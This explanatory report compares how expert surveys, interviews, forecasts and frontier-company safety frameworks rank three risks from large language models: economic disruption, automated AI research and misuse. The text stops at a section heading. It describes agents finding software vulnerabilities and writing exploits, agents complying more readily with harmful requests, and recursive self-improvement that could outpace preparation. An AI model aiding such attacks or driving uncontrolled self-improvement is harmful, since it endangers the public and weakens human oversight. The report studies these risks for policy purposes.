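# Which risks from large language models should come first: economic disruption, self-improving AI research, or misuse

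## The three kinds of harm and what it means to rank them

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the words that come next in that text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers whose writing team included more than 100 independent experts.

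People who study the harms of large language models disagree about which harm to deal with first. The candidates include economic disruption, AI systems that speed up AI research, and deliberate misuse. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use the word "first" in at least five senses.

### How a text predictor became an agent

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, define a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words or other pieces of text. The usual method builds up the probability of a whole text from one prediction at a time:

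p(w) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of the next piece of text given everything before it. During training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the training texts more probable. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The finished model produces only probabilities. A separate step uses them to pick the next piece, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

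The model described so far does not act on the world, and in 2021 Weidinger and colleagues used the term "language agent" for a system that could only output text. But developers now put an ordinary program around the model. The program checks each output for instructions such as "open this file" or "run this code", carries them out, and adds the results to the text from which the model makes its next prediction. By repeating this loop, the system can write software, test it and fix the errors, perhaps without anyone checking its work in between. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "AI agent" for a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

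The same assessment, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, found agents more capable than a year earlier but still prone to basic errors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common. It also reports that a model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot. Safety therefore depends on the agent's tools and surroundings as well as the model.

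### The three harms

Economic disruption has two parts. One is labour displacement, which means workers losing jobs, hours, pay or openings because AI does the work instead. The other is the concentration of economic power among the owners of AI systems. If a retailer that used to hire two graduates a year to write product descriptions now hires none because AI writes them, that is displacement, but layoff counts don't include it because nobody was dismissed. Early evidence in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fits this pattern. It shows no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, including writing.

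Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of the people who build AI systems. Suppose an engineer gives an agent the code that trains her company's next model and tells it to make training faster. Overnight the agent tries two hundred changes and keeps the nine that help. This hurts nobody by itself, but it could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation better or faster. If the loop runs quickly, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. Much of the damage would then occur through other harms, such as misuse, which makes it hard to rank automated AI research against them.

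Misuse is a person or group deliberately using an AI system to do harm. It does not include harm that an AI system starts on its own. For example, a criminal gang might have an agent search a hospital's software for weaknesses and then write the code to exploit one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and reports that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Spreading falsehoods on purpose is also misuse. Researchers often call this disinformation and use "misinformation" for falsehoods spread without that intent.

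### Five meanings of "first"

Someone who puts a risk first may mean that it is the most likely, that it will arrive soonest, that it carries the largest expected harm, that extra effort would reduce it the most, or that it gets the least attention for its size. Two people who agree on every fact about AI could therefore still rank the risks differently.

Likelihood is the simplest of these and the least useful alone, since a near-certain nuisance would outrank a one-in-ten disaster. Timing matters too, because some later harms need years of preparation and can't wait until earlier ones are dealt with. There is also an argument for dealing with early harms even when they are smaller, because they could damage the institutions people will need to handle later ones. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein makes this point in *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, where he lists "cascading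 consequences" among his criteria for choosing a risk to work on, along with probability, severity and one's own comparative advantage.

The textbook way to rank risks is by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size if it happens. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) point out that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to rank risks this way and to spend effort in proportion. But any such ranking needs a common unit for lost careers, lost lives and lost elections. Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 experts to rate AI risks, concede that the levels on their severity scale might not be equivalent across kinds of harm.

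A large expected harm may be one that nobody knows how to reduce. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability, which is how much a given effort would reduce a risk. They note that a catastrophic risk with no good remedy might call for a different response, such as restricting deployment, while a moderate one might be very easy to fix. *Expert Survey* (2025), by contrast, asked specialists about areas of research on AI reliability and security, and ranked each area by its importance multiplied by its tractability. It defined these terms to estimate the reduction in severe harm that one could expect from $10 million of funding. Because it ranks research areas and not harms, one cannot compare positions in its ranking with positions in a severity ranking.

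Neglect is the sense people most often misapply. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) scored technical problems on how much progress would reduce risk, how much research is already under way, and how much progress one can expect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns against two errors in using these factors. First, people forget that the factors apply at the margin, to one more researcher choosing a problem. If a whole research community left the crowded problems, those problems would become neglected. Second, people rely too heavily on neglectedness because it is the easiest factor to estimate, when they should multiply all three.

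A harm can also get too little attention because it is dull. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term "trajectory neglect" for the tendency to underestimate harms that build up over a history of AI use, in a field that concentrates on vivid catastrophes and single incidents. The paper argues that low visibility is a bad reason to take slow harms less seriously, but it does not claim that they outrank existential threats. Job displacement through openings that never appear seems a plausible example of this neglect.

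### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers, with size measured in a common unit of harm. Labour displacement has a probability of 0.5 and a size of 2, misuse has a probability of 0.1 and a size of 15, and automated AI research has a probability of 0.3 and a size of 2.

Displacement is the most likely of the three harms, but misuse has the highest direct expected harm. Multiplying probability by size gives 1.5 for misuse, 1.0 for displacement and 0.6 for automated AI research.

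Now suppose that automated AI research, if it happens, would also triple the other two harms. Those harms total 2.5, so tripling them would add 2 × 2.5 = 5. Automated AI research has a probability of 0.3, so the expected indirect harm is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. Adding the direct harm of 0.6 gives 2.1, so automated AI research ranks first.

The 1.5 of knock-on harm can be counted only once. It consists of extra displacement and extra misuse, so an analyst could equally count it under those two harms, which would change the order again.

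| Invented figures | Direct expected harm | Knock-on entered under automated AI research | Knock-on entered under the harms it enlarges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour displacement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Misuse | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Automated AI research | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Entering the 1.5 in either place is defensible, but entering it in both gives a total of 6.1 when the correct total is 4.6. It is easy to count it twice by mistake when one specialist estimates misuse, including how faster AI progress will affect it, and another estimates automated AI research, including its effects on misuse.

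Automated AI research's lead also depends heavily on the multiplier. If faster research only doubled the other harms, automated AI research would total 1.35, behind misuse at 1.5. With these figures, the multiplier has to exceed 2.2 for automated AI research to move ahead, even when all the knock-on harm is counted towards its total. The arithmetic also assumes that the three events are independent, and real risks may well not be. Saeri and colleagues caution that the catastrophic outcomes their experts rated are probably correlated, and they did not assess the chance of several happening together.

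Tractability can change the ranking again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fixed sum of money could cut displacement by 30% or misuse by 10%. Measured by direct expected harm, it would remove 0.3 units of displacement or 0.15 units of misuse, so displacement would rank first again. That ranking still wouldn't determine how to divide a larger budget, since the next sum spent on the same risk may achieve less.

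### How researchers sorted the harms in 2021

Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, began their paper in autumn 2020 and finished it in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They identified 21 risks and sorted them into six areas:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses
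- harms from the way people interact with chatbots
- automation, access and environmental harms

The categories group harms by the mechanism behind them, without ranking them. The closest thing to a ranking is the label on each risk, "observed" or "anticipated", which describes the timing of the harm rather than its size.

Eleven of the 21 risks are labeled "observed", including all four in the area of discrimination and toxic language. Job loss and the four malicious uses (disinformation, fraud, code for cyberattacks or weapons, and surveillance and censorship) are labeled "anticipated". At the time, the evidence for misuse was mostly demonstrations. For example, a college student had used GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News, and few readers noticed it was fake. People still had to check and fix code from language models, though Weidinger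 and colleagues expected that need to shrink and named malware as one possible result. The labels for misuse and job loss would both need revising now, given what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* records about attackers and, more tentatively, about young workers.

They considered the risk of widespread unemployment in the short to medium term relatively low, judging from early AI applications and from industrial robots. They worried more about the quality of the new jobs, with a few well-paid ones in research and development and many poorly paid ones, such as monitoring a model's output for mistakes. They also expected the effects to differ by occupation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics was then projecting that customer-service jobs would decline by 2029 and that demand for translators would grow rapidly, despite better translation software.

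Automated AI research is not among the 21 risks. Weidinger and colleagues did mention that language models might take over writing computer code, but they treated this as an employment issue. They probably omitted automated AI research because they excluded risks that required superintelligence or capabilities they expected to be several years away, so the omission is weak evidence of how likely or serious they thought it would be.

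The omission has partly carried over into later lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses emerging risks under eight headings, none of which is automated AI research. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a synthesis of many earlier classifications, started from the framework in *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, Weidinger's follow-up to the 2021 paper. The repository grew into the list of 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues put to their experts. In that list, "AI development" falls under the broader category "dangerous capabilities", alongside deception, cyber-offence and several others, so the experts could not rate the severity of automated AI research separately.

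## How researchers rank the harms when asked

None of the surveys below asked researchers to rank economic disruption, automated AI research and misuse directly. The closest is the study by Saeri and colleagues, in which experts rated 24 risks. They rated weapons and cyberattacks almost the same as the broad category that includes automated AI research, and the concentration of power slightly lower. Automated AI research looks much more prominent in 25 interviews, though the interviewers found many of their participants through research on self-improving AI. In mid-2026 a forecasting panel estimated the probabilities of specific disasters, which provides a useful check on the other two studies.

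### Ratings of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and answer again. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and the study came out in June 2026. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed every round. About 45% of those who gave their type of employer worked at universities, and only nine people worked at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models.

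For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, covering the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harms included more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, and non-financial harms such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this twice, once assuming that nobody would add new measures against AI risks ("business as usual") and once assuming that governments and organisations would make cost-effective efforts to reduce them ("pragmatic mitigations").

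| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming this field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% | 80 |
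| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% | 68 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% (inferred) | 71 |
| Inequality and unemployment | at most 3.44 (inferred) | roughly 11 to 19% (inferred) | 11% | 66 |

The gaps between the top risks in this table are too small to rank them. Three risks tie on mean severity at 3.49, and false information, in fifth place, is 0.05 behind them on a five-point scale. The interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, which includes the estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues calculated these intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the answers many times to see how far the average moves. The intervals account for how results might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but not for the possibility that such experts as a group are too worried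 or not worried enough.

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a one-in-ten chance of causing catastrophe. The estimate for the leading risk was only about twice that level.

The risks also rank differently by mean severity than by chance of catastrophe. Competitive dynamics, meaning races between companies or countries, tied for first on severity, but among the five most severe risks it ranked fourth on chance of catastrophe. AI misalignment, where a system acts against the goals of its designers or users, missed the top five on severity, although its chance of catastrophe was about 17%, well above the 12.8% for false information.

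An invented example shows how this can happen. One expert puts 20% on catastrophic harm, 30% on severe, 30% on substantial, 15% on minor and 5% on negligible. Another rules out catastrophe and puts 50% on severe, 45% on substantial and 5% on minor. Both forecasts have a mean severity of 3.45.

Mean severity doesn't measure expected harm, because it uses evenly spaced scores for harms that are not evenly spaced. A "substantial" financial loss, of up to $100 million, scores 3, while a catastrophic one, of $100 billion or more, scores 5. Averaging these scores gives the largest disasters far less weight than multiplying probability by size would. The chance of catastrophe is more useful to someone who cares mostly about those disasters, though it treats a $100 billion loss and a $10 trillion loss the same.

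### Jobs and power after mitigation

Economic harms look more prominent when the experts assume some effort to reduce the risks. Under that assumption, they still put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for five risks: 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for inequality and unemployment and for power centralization.

The starting figure for inequality and unemployment must be higher than 11%, but probably not above about 19%. Saeri and colleagues name the four risks with the largest falls, the smallest of which is 8 percentage points. Inequality and unemployment isn't among the four, so it presumably fell by no more than that. Its final figure is within a percentage point of weapons and cyberattacks.

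The numbers are only weak evidence that economic harms are harder to mitigate than misuse. Power centralization fell by about 39% of its starting value, only slightly less than dangerous capabilities (44%) and weapons and cyberattacks (43%). Competitive dynamics, which one might expect to be just as hard to mitigate, fell by 58%. Some of the experts did think economic harms were harder to mitigate. One argued that power centralization is unusually persistent because the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

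Saeri and colleagues caution that their design can't separate the effect of greater tractability from that of mitigations already under way, or from that of higher starting numbers, which have further to fall. They described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined stricter testing of models while another imagined retraining schemes for workers.

### Different experts for each risk

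The experts rated only the fields in which they claimed knowledge, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Any two rows of the table therefore reflect the views of different, though overlapping, panels. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be particularly alarmed about their own subject. They also warn that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

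One question avoids the problem of separate panels because all 272 experts saw the full list of risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer share a basic set of facts, tied at 21.6%.

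If the experts had spread their three choices evenly across the 24 risks, 12.5% of them would have picked each one. The leading risks got roughly twice that share. But nearly three-quarters of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks off their lists, and only about 14 more people chose the first-place risk than the fifth. The vote is much stronger evidence for a loose group of leading worries than for a single top risk.

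The vote also differs from the severity ratings in places. Overreliance on AI came eighth in the vote and twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues mention two possible reasons. The experts may have given weight to harms that the severity scale misses, or they may know less about risks outside their own fields and have gone by what was prominent at the time.

### How the categories shape the order

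The study's categories don't match misuse, economic disruption and automated AI research. Automated AI research fits worst, because it is only one of the eight abilities grouped under dangerous capabilities. If the experts were consistent, the chance that it directly causes a catastrophe would be at most 21.5%. But an expert might count job losses from faster AI progress under unemployment, and the study gives no way to separate them out.

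Misuse appears in several rows. The weapons and cyberattacks row covers people deliberately using AI as a tool, while the dangerous capabilities row covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system helping someone make a bioweapon could belong in both. Disinformation has its own row, and so do fraud and scams. Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, told MIT's Sloan business school that the dangerous capabilities include things people could already do but "now could do much more easily", which sounds a lot like making misuse easier.

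Economic disruption is also split across three rows. The row for power centralization covers the concentration of wealth and control, the row for inequality and unemployment covers jobs, and the third covers the "devaluation of human effort", including disruption to creative and knowledge-based industries. Merging rows could change the order. Suppose the chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment is 15%. Combined with the 18% for power centralization, the chance of at least one of the two would be between 18%, if the first happens only when the second does, and 33%, if they never happen together. Merging the misuse rows would raise misuse too, and nobody can say which would rank higher without knowing the overlaps.

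False information, one of the five most severe risks, covers AI systems that "inadvertently" produce or spread falsehoods, such as a chatbot giving wrong medical advice. Deliberate propaganda falls under a separate category, disinformation and influence, which ranked high in the vote on top concerns but isn't in the top five for severity.

Losses of $100 billion count as "catastrophic" even if nobody dies, so a 21% chance of catastrophe is not a 21% chance of mass death. In a trial of the questionnaire, Saeri and colleagues had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. The experts also counted harm in different ways. One added up the yearly cost of biased decisions across entire economies. Another asked whether the question was about total harm or the extra harm compared with a world without AI, which would give very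 different answers for something like fraud.

### Automated AI research in 25 interviews

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers directly about automated AI research. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

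Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 20 of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In a later paper, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) count 14 of 25 who ranked it a serious or primary risk, based on a chart in the interview paper.

Field and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 20, but the most likely explanation for the gap is that the two numbers come from different ways of sorting the interviews. For the charts, they had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, assign each participant to a position based on the anonymised transcripts, with "unsure" as an option. The first author identified the broader themes by reading the transcripts. He found the view that automated research would amplify other AI risks in 18 transcripts, and the fear that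 society couldn't adapt in time in 17. A participant could say both things without saying where the risk ranks, and a strict sorting of positions might then leave that person out.

The abstract and the body of the paper differ elsewhere too. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. According to the body, 20 participants clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, and only half of them expected companies to keep such models internal. The abstract also lists power concentration among the most frequently raised concerns, but according to the body it appears in only six transcripts. It seems safest to say that between 14 and 20 of the 25 participants (56% to 80%) ranked automated AI research very high, which is a majority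 on either count but a wide range.

The way Field and colleagues found participants is a bigger problem than the way they counted them. They invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. Seven participants came from searches for papers using phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion". Eight came from conference workshops, including one on self-improving models. The other ten came through referrals and contacts from a training programme in AI safety research. The interviewers looked for critics and asked participants to suggest people who would disagree with them. Even so, people who have written about self-improving AI are more likely than other researchers to think it important, whichever side they take.

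The order of the questions may have shifted answers in the same direction. In the script, the question about how worried people were compared with other AI risks came after ten others, nearly all of them about AI speeding up AI research. One asked about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities within about a year. The definition was also loose, covering any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, so one participant could have been thinking of a coding assistant and another of a laboratory without human researchers.

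Field and colleagues report the reasons their interviewees gave, but they make no claim about AI researchers in general, and their interviews can't support one. Two of the less common reasons overlap with economic disruption. Six transcripts include concerns about people losing their jobs or relevance, and six include concerns about one company or country pulling so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

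### Laboratories and universities

The participants at frontier companies all said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. They tended to see a fairly clear path to automating AI research. The academics were more divided. Several expected major obstacles, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers even think about the problem.

Participants from the companies attributed this split to experience, since they had watched one argument after another about the limits of AI turn out to be wrong. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Believers may also leave universities for the companies, which would produce the split even if working there changed nobody's mind. Academics also face pressures, and one participant said that raising an intelligence explosion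 in academic circles could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

All of these explanations could be true at once, and the interviews can't show how much each contributes. But the split affects how to read a headline number, because the studies sampled different groups. Eleven of the 25 interviewees were current or former employees of frontier companies, while only nine of the 272 experts in the Delphi study currently worked at one. Participants familiar with Chinese AI research, and several with European views, also described more scepticism in those places than in Silicon Valley, though Field and colleagues call this evidence speculative.

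Many participants who took the risk of a runaway loop seriously were still sceptical that it would happen. Sixteen transcripts include technical doubts about explosive growth, such as limits on computing power or data, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Someone can think explosive growth unlikely and still rank it near the top if the consequences would be large enough.

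The interviews are also over a year old, which is a long time in AI research. At the time, participants described AI systems that could handle software tasks of one or two hours. According to Anthropic figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves the result. The same participants might well rank the risk higher or lower today.

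### Red lines: a high ranking without an agreed remedy

Field and colleagues also asked participants whether there were any red lines for automated AI research, meaning limits set in advance that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if crossed. Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw difficulties.

Deciding where to draw the line is one difficulty. A ban on "autonomous self-improvement" would describe the danger, but people would argue about what counts because ordinary software already optimises other software. A score on a particular test would be clear, but it could flag safe models and miss dangerous ones. As a forecasting researcher put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk itself.

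Participants also worried about checking compliance. A researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance. Timing is another problem, because a red line could block useful work if drawn too early and have no effect if drawn too late. One researcher at a frontier company predicted that thresholds fixed now would look silly in hindsight. He may be right. A rule made a few years ago might have treated AI writing most of a laboratory's code as an emergency, and Bodkin and colleagues say that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Someone who favours red lines could reply that this is the sort of change that should have triggered a response.

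In the interviews, the best argument for red lines came from a former frontier-company researcher, who called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule misses a lot, but everyone can see whether somebody has broken it.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without the interviewer raising it. They suggested compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, and more outside visibility into the models companies use internally. Under these proposals, governments would learn what is happening but would not have to act on it. So although most of the group ranks automated AI research very high, they have no agreed way to reduce the risk, and it might rank lower if tractability were taken into account.

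### Forecasts of specific disasters

Asking about defined events avoids some of the problems with asking about categories. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the ninth wave of a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. They answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

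The median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the public 35%. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, and an even chance that it will come by 2035.

Multiplying the medians gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximate because medians don't multiply exactly. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues reported a higher chance, 21.5% by 2030, for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. The financial threshold was the same.

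Different questions can explain part of the gap between the two results. The panel had to imagine an event, while the Delphi experts could also count losses that build up gradually and damage to democracy, rights or privacy. The rest of the gap may come from who answered. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, and Saeri and colleagues concede that such specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. The panel's lower figures matter to anyone using the 21.5% as a plain probability of disaster.

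The panel's forecasters most often expected a major event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. Military systems came next. Transport accidents and people deliberately turning AI into a weapon ranked lower. These answers don't put deliberate misuse clearly first. A power grid accident wouldn't be misuse, and it would also fit poorly under automated AI research or economic disruption.

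The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people, within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow AI progress to 2030, where AI is a capable assistant, and rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress | Rapid divided by slow |
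|---|---|---|---|
| AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | 1.2 |
| For 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | 1.4 |
| For 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | 1.5 |

The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

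These ratios are the closest thing in the surveys to an estimate of how much other harms would grow if AI progress sped up. The invented example in the previous section used the same multiplier for every harm, but the panel's answers suggest that the multipliers should differ. By the panel's estimates, moving from slow to rapid progress raises the chance of a global catastrophe by mid-century fivefold but raises cybercrime losses by only half. The case for putting automated AI research first will therefore look much stronger to someone worried about catastrophe than to someone worried about fraud. The ratios also don't isolate the effect of automated AI research, because rapid progress could come from more computing power or better ideas from human researchers.

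The cybercrime forecasts are less alarming than they first appear, because the median expert expects losses to grow more slowly than in recent years even if AI progress is rapid. Losses reported to the FBI from cyber-enabled crime rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median forecasts for 2031 imply growth of about 14% a year with slow AI progress and 22% with rapid progress. The experts could be too cautious, and they gave a one-in-four chance of losses reaching $93 billion or more with rapid progress. Many respondents expected AI-enabled deception to be a main driver of losses, through deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages. That would make fraud against ordinary people at least as important to these forecasts as attacks on computer systems.

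The panel's evidence on the concentration of power is political rather than economic. China and Russia are currently the only countries among the ten largest economies that the Economist Intelligence Unit classifies as authoritarian. The median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040, but gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will be authoritarian by then if AI progresses rapidly. Those who expected more authoritarian states pointed to AI's usefulness for surveillance, censorship and repression.

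The forecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order didn't count toward the forecast because the models had already been released, which suggests that a forecast about initial releases can leave out quite a lot of government action.

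This wave had no headline question about job losses because an earlier wave had covered the economy, so its results don't show whether researchers rank job losses above or below the other harms.

### The surveys side by side

| | Saeri and colleagues | Field and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of answers | September to November 2025 | August and September 2025 | May and June 2026 |
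| Who answered | 272 specialists in AI risk | 25 AI researchers, 11 of them current or former frontier-company staff | AI experts, superforecasters and the public |
| Threshold for large harm | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or an equivalent harm without a price | None | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage; separately, deaths of over 10% of people |
| Misuse | 21.0% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks; first in the vote on concerns | No rating | Cyberattacks among the likeliest causes of a major event; deliberate weaponization lower |
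| Automated AI research | One item within dangerous capabilities (21.5%) | Very high for 14 to 20 of the 25 | Only indirectly, through rapid AI progress |
| Jobs and economic power | 18.0% for power centralization; both power and jobs at 11% after mitigation | Jobs and power each in six transcripts | No headline question on jobs |
| Main weakness | Different experts for each risk, and broad categories | Recruitment through work on self-improving AI | Does not rank the harms |

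The Delphi study classes a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe. The forecasting panel calls the same loss a "major harm event" and reserves "catastrophe" for something that would kill hundreds of millions of people. Quoting a 21.5% chance of catastrophe beside a 1% chance without these definitions makes the two groups look much further apart than they are.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, published in January 2026, covers global risks of every kind and isn't a survey of AI researchers, so AI's rank in it would be weak evidence of how people who study AI order its harms. But it has the same classification problem. The report treats "technological acceleration", like geostrategic shifts, climate change and demographic change, as one of four structural forces that amplify other trends. Such a force doesn't fit naturally in a list of separate risks, and neither does automated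 AI research.

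## How company safety rules and laws rank the harms

Unlike opinion surveys, safety rules commit a company to testing its models for certain abilities, and sometimes to holding back a model that has them. Biological and chemical weapons and automated AI research rank highest in these rules, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for them. The companies disagree about cyberattacks and manipulation, and none has a threshold for job losses.

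A threshold is a written description of a capability that would require extra protection if a model had it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for severe harm, defined as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model at the "High" threshold would make existing routes to such harm significantly easier, and it needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" threshold would open a new kind of route, and it needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

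In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives meaningful help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with the tools available in 2021, so facts that were easy to find online that year don't count. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole engineering process on its own.

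### The thresholds side by side

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, for novel ones, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, and groups machine-learning research with misalignment. The company published this version in April 2026, according to the outside summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

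The table's legal column relies on the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on May 28 to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework gives one company's reading of the two sets of rules and merges them, so either set may require more than the table suggests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | EU code and Californian law, as OpenAI applies them |
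|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | High and Critical thresholds | No threshold | Threshold | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical misuse | High and Critical thresholds | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Threshold | Three tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Dropped in April 2025 | No threshold | Threshold | Listed, without tiers |
| Automated AI research | High and Critical thresholds | One threshold | Threshold | Covered under loss of control |
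| Labour displacement | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | Not listed |

Anthropic's cyber entry is empty, which is surprising given how high cyberattacks ranked in the surveys. Its definition of catastrophe may be part of the reason. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and says its usage policy and societal impacts research address other concerns. A wave of expensive cyberattacks could therefore meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm but not Anthropic's definition of catastrophe.

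The legal threshold is much lower than either. For legal purposes, OpenAI assesses harms that include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. An attack on a hospital network that killed 60 people would meet that threshold but fall far short of the "thousands" in OpenAI's own framework.

The similar entries in the table are not independent judgments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing its criteria for which harms to track. A harm that the first frameworks left out could therefore be missing from later rules because nobody reconsidered it.

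### What can hold up a release

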